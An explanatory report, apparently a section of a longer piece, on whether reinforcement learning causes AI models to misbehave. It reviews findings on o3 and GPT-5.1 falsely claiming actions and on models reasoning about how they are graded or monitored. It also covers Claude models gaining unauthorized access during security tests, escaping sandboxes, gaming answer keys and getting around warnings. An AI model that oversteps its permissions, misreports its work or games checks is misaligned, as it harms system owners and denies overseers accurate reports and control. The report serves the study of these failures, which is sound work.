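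Transluce suggested several causes for the false claims it documented in o3. Training that rewards only correct outcomes gives a model little reason to admit that it can't solve a problem. The model may also have learned to rely on tools that were missing in the tests. And because it no longer had access to its reasoning from earlier turns, it may have invented an explanation when a user asked how it had reached an answer. The first cause would be spillover if the reward came from math or code and the false claims appeared in conversation, but the last would not require spillover. As an outside group, Transluce couldn't retrain o3 to test these hypotheses.

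OpenAI found a related change in o3's factual answers. According to its system card, quoted by Willison (2025), o3 answered 59% of questions correctly on an internal test called PersonQA and hallucinated on 33%. The figures for o1, an earlier reasoning model, were 47% and 16%. If these are shares of all questions, o3 answered 92% of them and o1 answered 63%, with correct answers rising by 12 percentage points and wrong ones by 17. A reward that doesn't penalize wrong answers would encourage a model to answer more questions despite the added errors, but OpenAI wrote that it needed more research to understand the cause.

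Wang and colleagues ran a closer test on two copies of an o3-mini model. False claims about missing tools increased only under the weak grader, which suggests that the increase came from the grader's quality rather than from outcome rewards in general.

GPT-5.1 also misrepresented its actions, and OpenAI gave a more specific explanation. In a passage quoted by the forum user Jayjader, the company traces the behavior to a training bug that rewarded superficial use of the web tool. The model learned to use its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched, and this made up most of its deceptive behavior after release. The explanation is plausible because the bug rewarded the same kind of tool use that the model learned, and comparing training runs with and without the bug would test this directly. OpenAI included the behavior in its deception tests for GPT-5.4 Thinking in March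 2026.

By September 2026, invented actions had become less common. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the new model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on coding tasks chosen to elicit dishonesty. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. In a separate test with a missing search tool, Sol failed to mention that the tool was missing ten times as often. OpenAI changed the pre-training data and the grading in reinforcement learning, among other things, so the improvement can't be traced to one reward.

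OpenAI found that o3 and newer models reasoned more about how a task would be graded or monitored as they went through reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities. The increase also appeared in games and alignment tests. This looks like spillover from training to unfamiliar tasks, but OpenAI compared the models over time without a control run. GPT-6 Astra also showed a slight increase during its training, and the size varied by dataset.

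### Persistence in Anthropic's models

Persistence can do harm when a model can't complete its task by legitimate means. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

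Anthropic identified two problems, *recklessness* and *biased reasoning*. It defines recklessness as a propensity to keep trying to solve a task even when this could lead to harm. In biased reasoning, a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies its actions. The models persisted at their assigned tasks and did not try to hide what they had done, so there was no sign that they had a separate goal.

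A model that works at a task for a long time doesn't always have a strong habit of persisting, though. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon its task but couldn't. An internal research model stopped when it realized its target was real, but it usually continued when Anthropic reran it from earlier points, so it may have stopped by chance.

Anthropic tested what influenced the models by editing the records of the incidents and rerunning the models from chosen points. When the edits added clearer signs that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 became much less likely to continue when the edits suggested that nobody had authorized its actions. These experiments test how a trained model responds to its situation, but they can't show which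 part of its training made it persistent.

### The search for a cause in training

Anthropic's search for a cause focused on biased reasoning, not recklessness. It used language models to search reinforcement learning records for mild forms of this reasoning, such as arguing that a shortcut was technically allowed. The table gives the percentage of training episodes with such reasoning.

| Model | Early in training | Middle | Late |
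|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 4.1 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 3.4 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.5 |

The rate of biased reasoning on training tasks didn't rise in any of the five models, so Anthropic concludes that these tasks don't directly encourage it. Anthropic found no single root cause. The training-task results alone don't rule out spillover, because the habit could still grow elsewhere, but scores on separate test scenarios didn't get worse either. On a scale from 1 (best) to 10, Claude Opus 5's average improved from 4.4 early in reinforcement learning to 1.7 near the end.

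Mythos 5 also reasoned differently in training than it did in the incident, where its excuse was that the situation wasn't real. That excuse appeared in only 0.5% of the training episodes flagged for the model. In 42.1%, it argued that the tests wouldn't check for a violation, and in another 15.5% it guessed what the answer key was likely to contain. Anthropic says it is unclear how closely the mild and severe forms of the behavior are related.

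In a small group of faulty computer-use tasks, some of which had no available solution, models tried unwanted actions on mock websites, reasoning that the actions were acceptable in a simulation. The models were right that the websites were fake, but Anthropic suggests that training on many simulated tasks may make models too ready to assume a simulation when they are unsure. It has not tested this by changing the share of simulated tasks. In Mythos 5, the behavior became less common over training but stayed more frequent than in most other recent models.

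### Rewarding a model for stopping

Anthropic tested a remedy. It built training tasks in which a legitimate obstacle made success impossible, and rewarded the model only for accepting failure without trying to get around the obstacle. These tasks are one kind of what Anthropic calls alignment environments. Anthropic took a version of Mythos 5 saved partway through reinforcement learning and continued training it with a broader set of these environments.

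| Version of Mythos 5 | Average biased reasoning score (1 is best) |
|---|---|
| Saved partway through training | 5.2 |
| Continued with more alignment environments | 2.8 |
| Final release | 4.1 |

Both continuations improved, so the 2.4-point before-and-after gain overstates the effect of the added environments. The gain over the released model was 1.3 points. This comparison is the closest Anthropic's investigation comes to a controlled test of training, and it supports the claim that adding such tasks reduces biased reasoning. It doesn't show that a lack of them caused the habit, and the score doesn't measure persistence separately. Anthropic also doesn't say whether a program or a learned judge scored these tasks.

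Anthropic had left early versions of these environments out of training for the released Mythos 5, partly because weak evidence suggested that they made the model lazy. The released version also had a new penalty for unnecessary clarifying questions, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic now says that removing the environments was a mistake and doubts that they caused much laziness. The concern was still reasonable, because Tong and colleagues found that too many unsolvable questions in training could lower accuracy on solvable ones.

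Unwanted persistence also appeared outside cybersecurity. In simulated software and data tasks that a model couldn't finish within its permitted environment, Mythos 5 tried to get outside it in 59% of runs, compared with 15% for Claude Opus 5 and none for Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic suspects that reward hacking in training explains most of the difference between models but has not confirmed this.

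OpenAI saw a related problem in its own use of a model trained for long tasks. The company's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. OpenAI paused access, then restored limited access after adding tests, training and monitoring.

In a later test, OpenAI gave models workplace tasks in which they ran into a warning or restriction. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. OpenAI built this test after training Astra, so Astra could not have learned the test itself.

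Another test in the same system card addresses spillover more directly. OpenAI had penalized cheating and unauthorized actions across other training tasks, then tested whether models would attack an off-limits part of the testing system while working on very hard security problems. Sol did so in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. The penalties may have carried over to this test, but Sol and Astra differ in too many ways to isolate the penalties' effect. In simulations by the UK AI Security Institute, however, Astra went beyond its assigned targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out.
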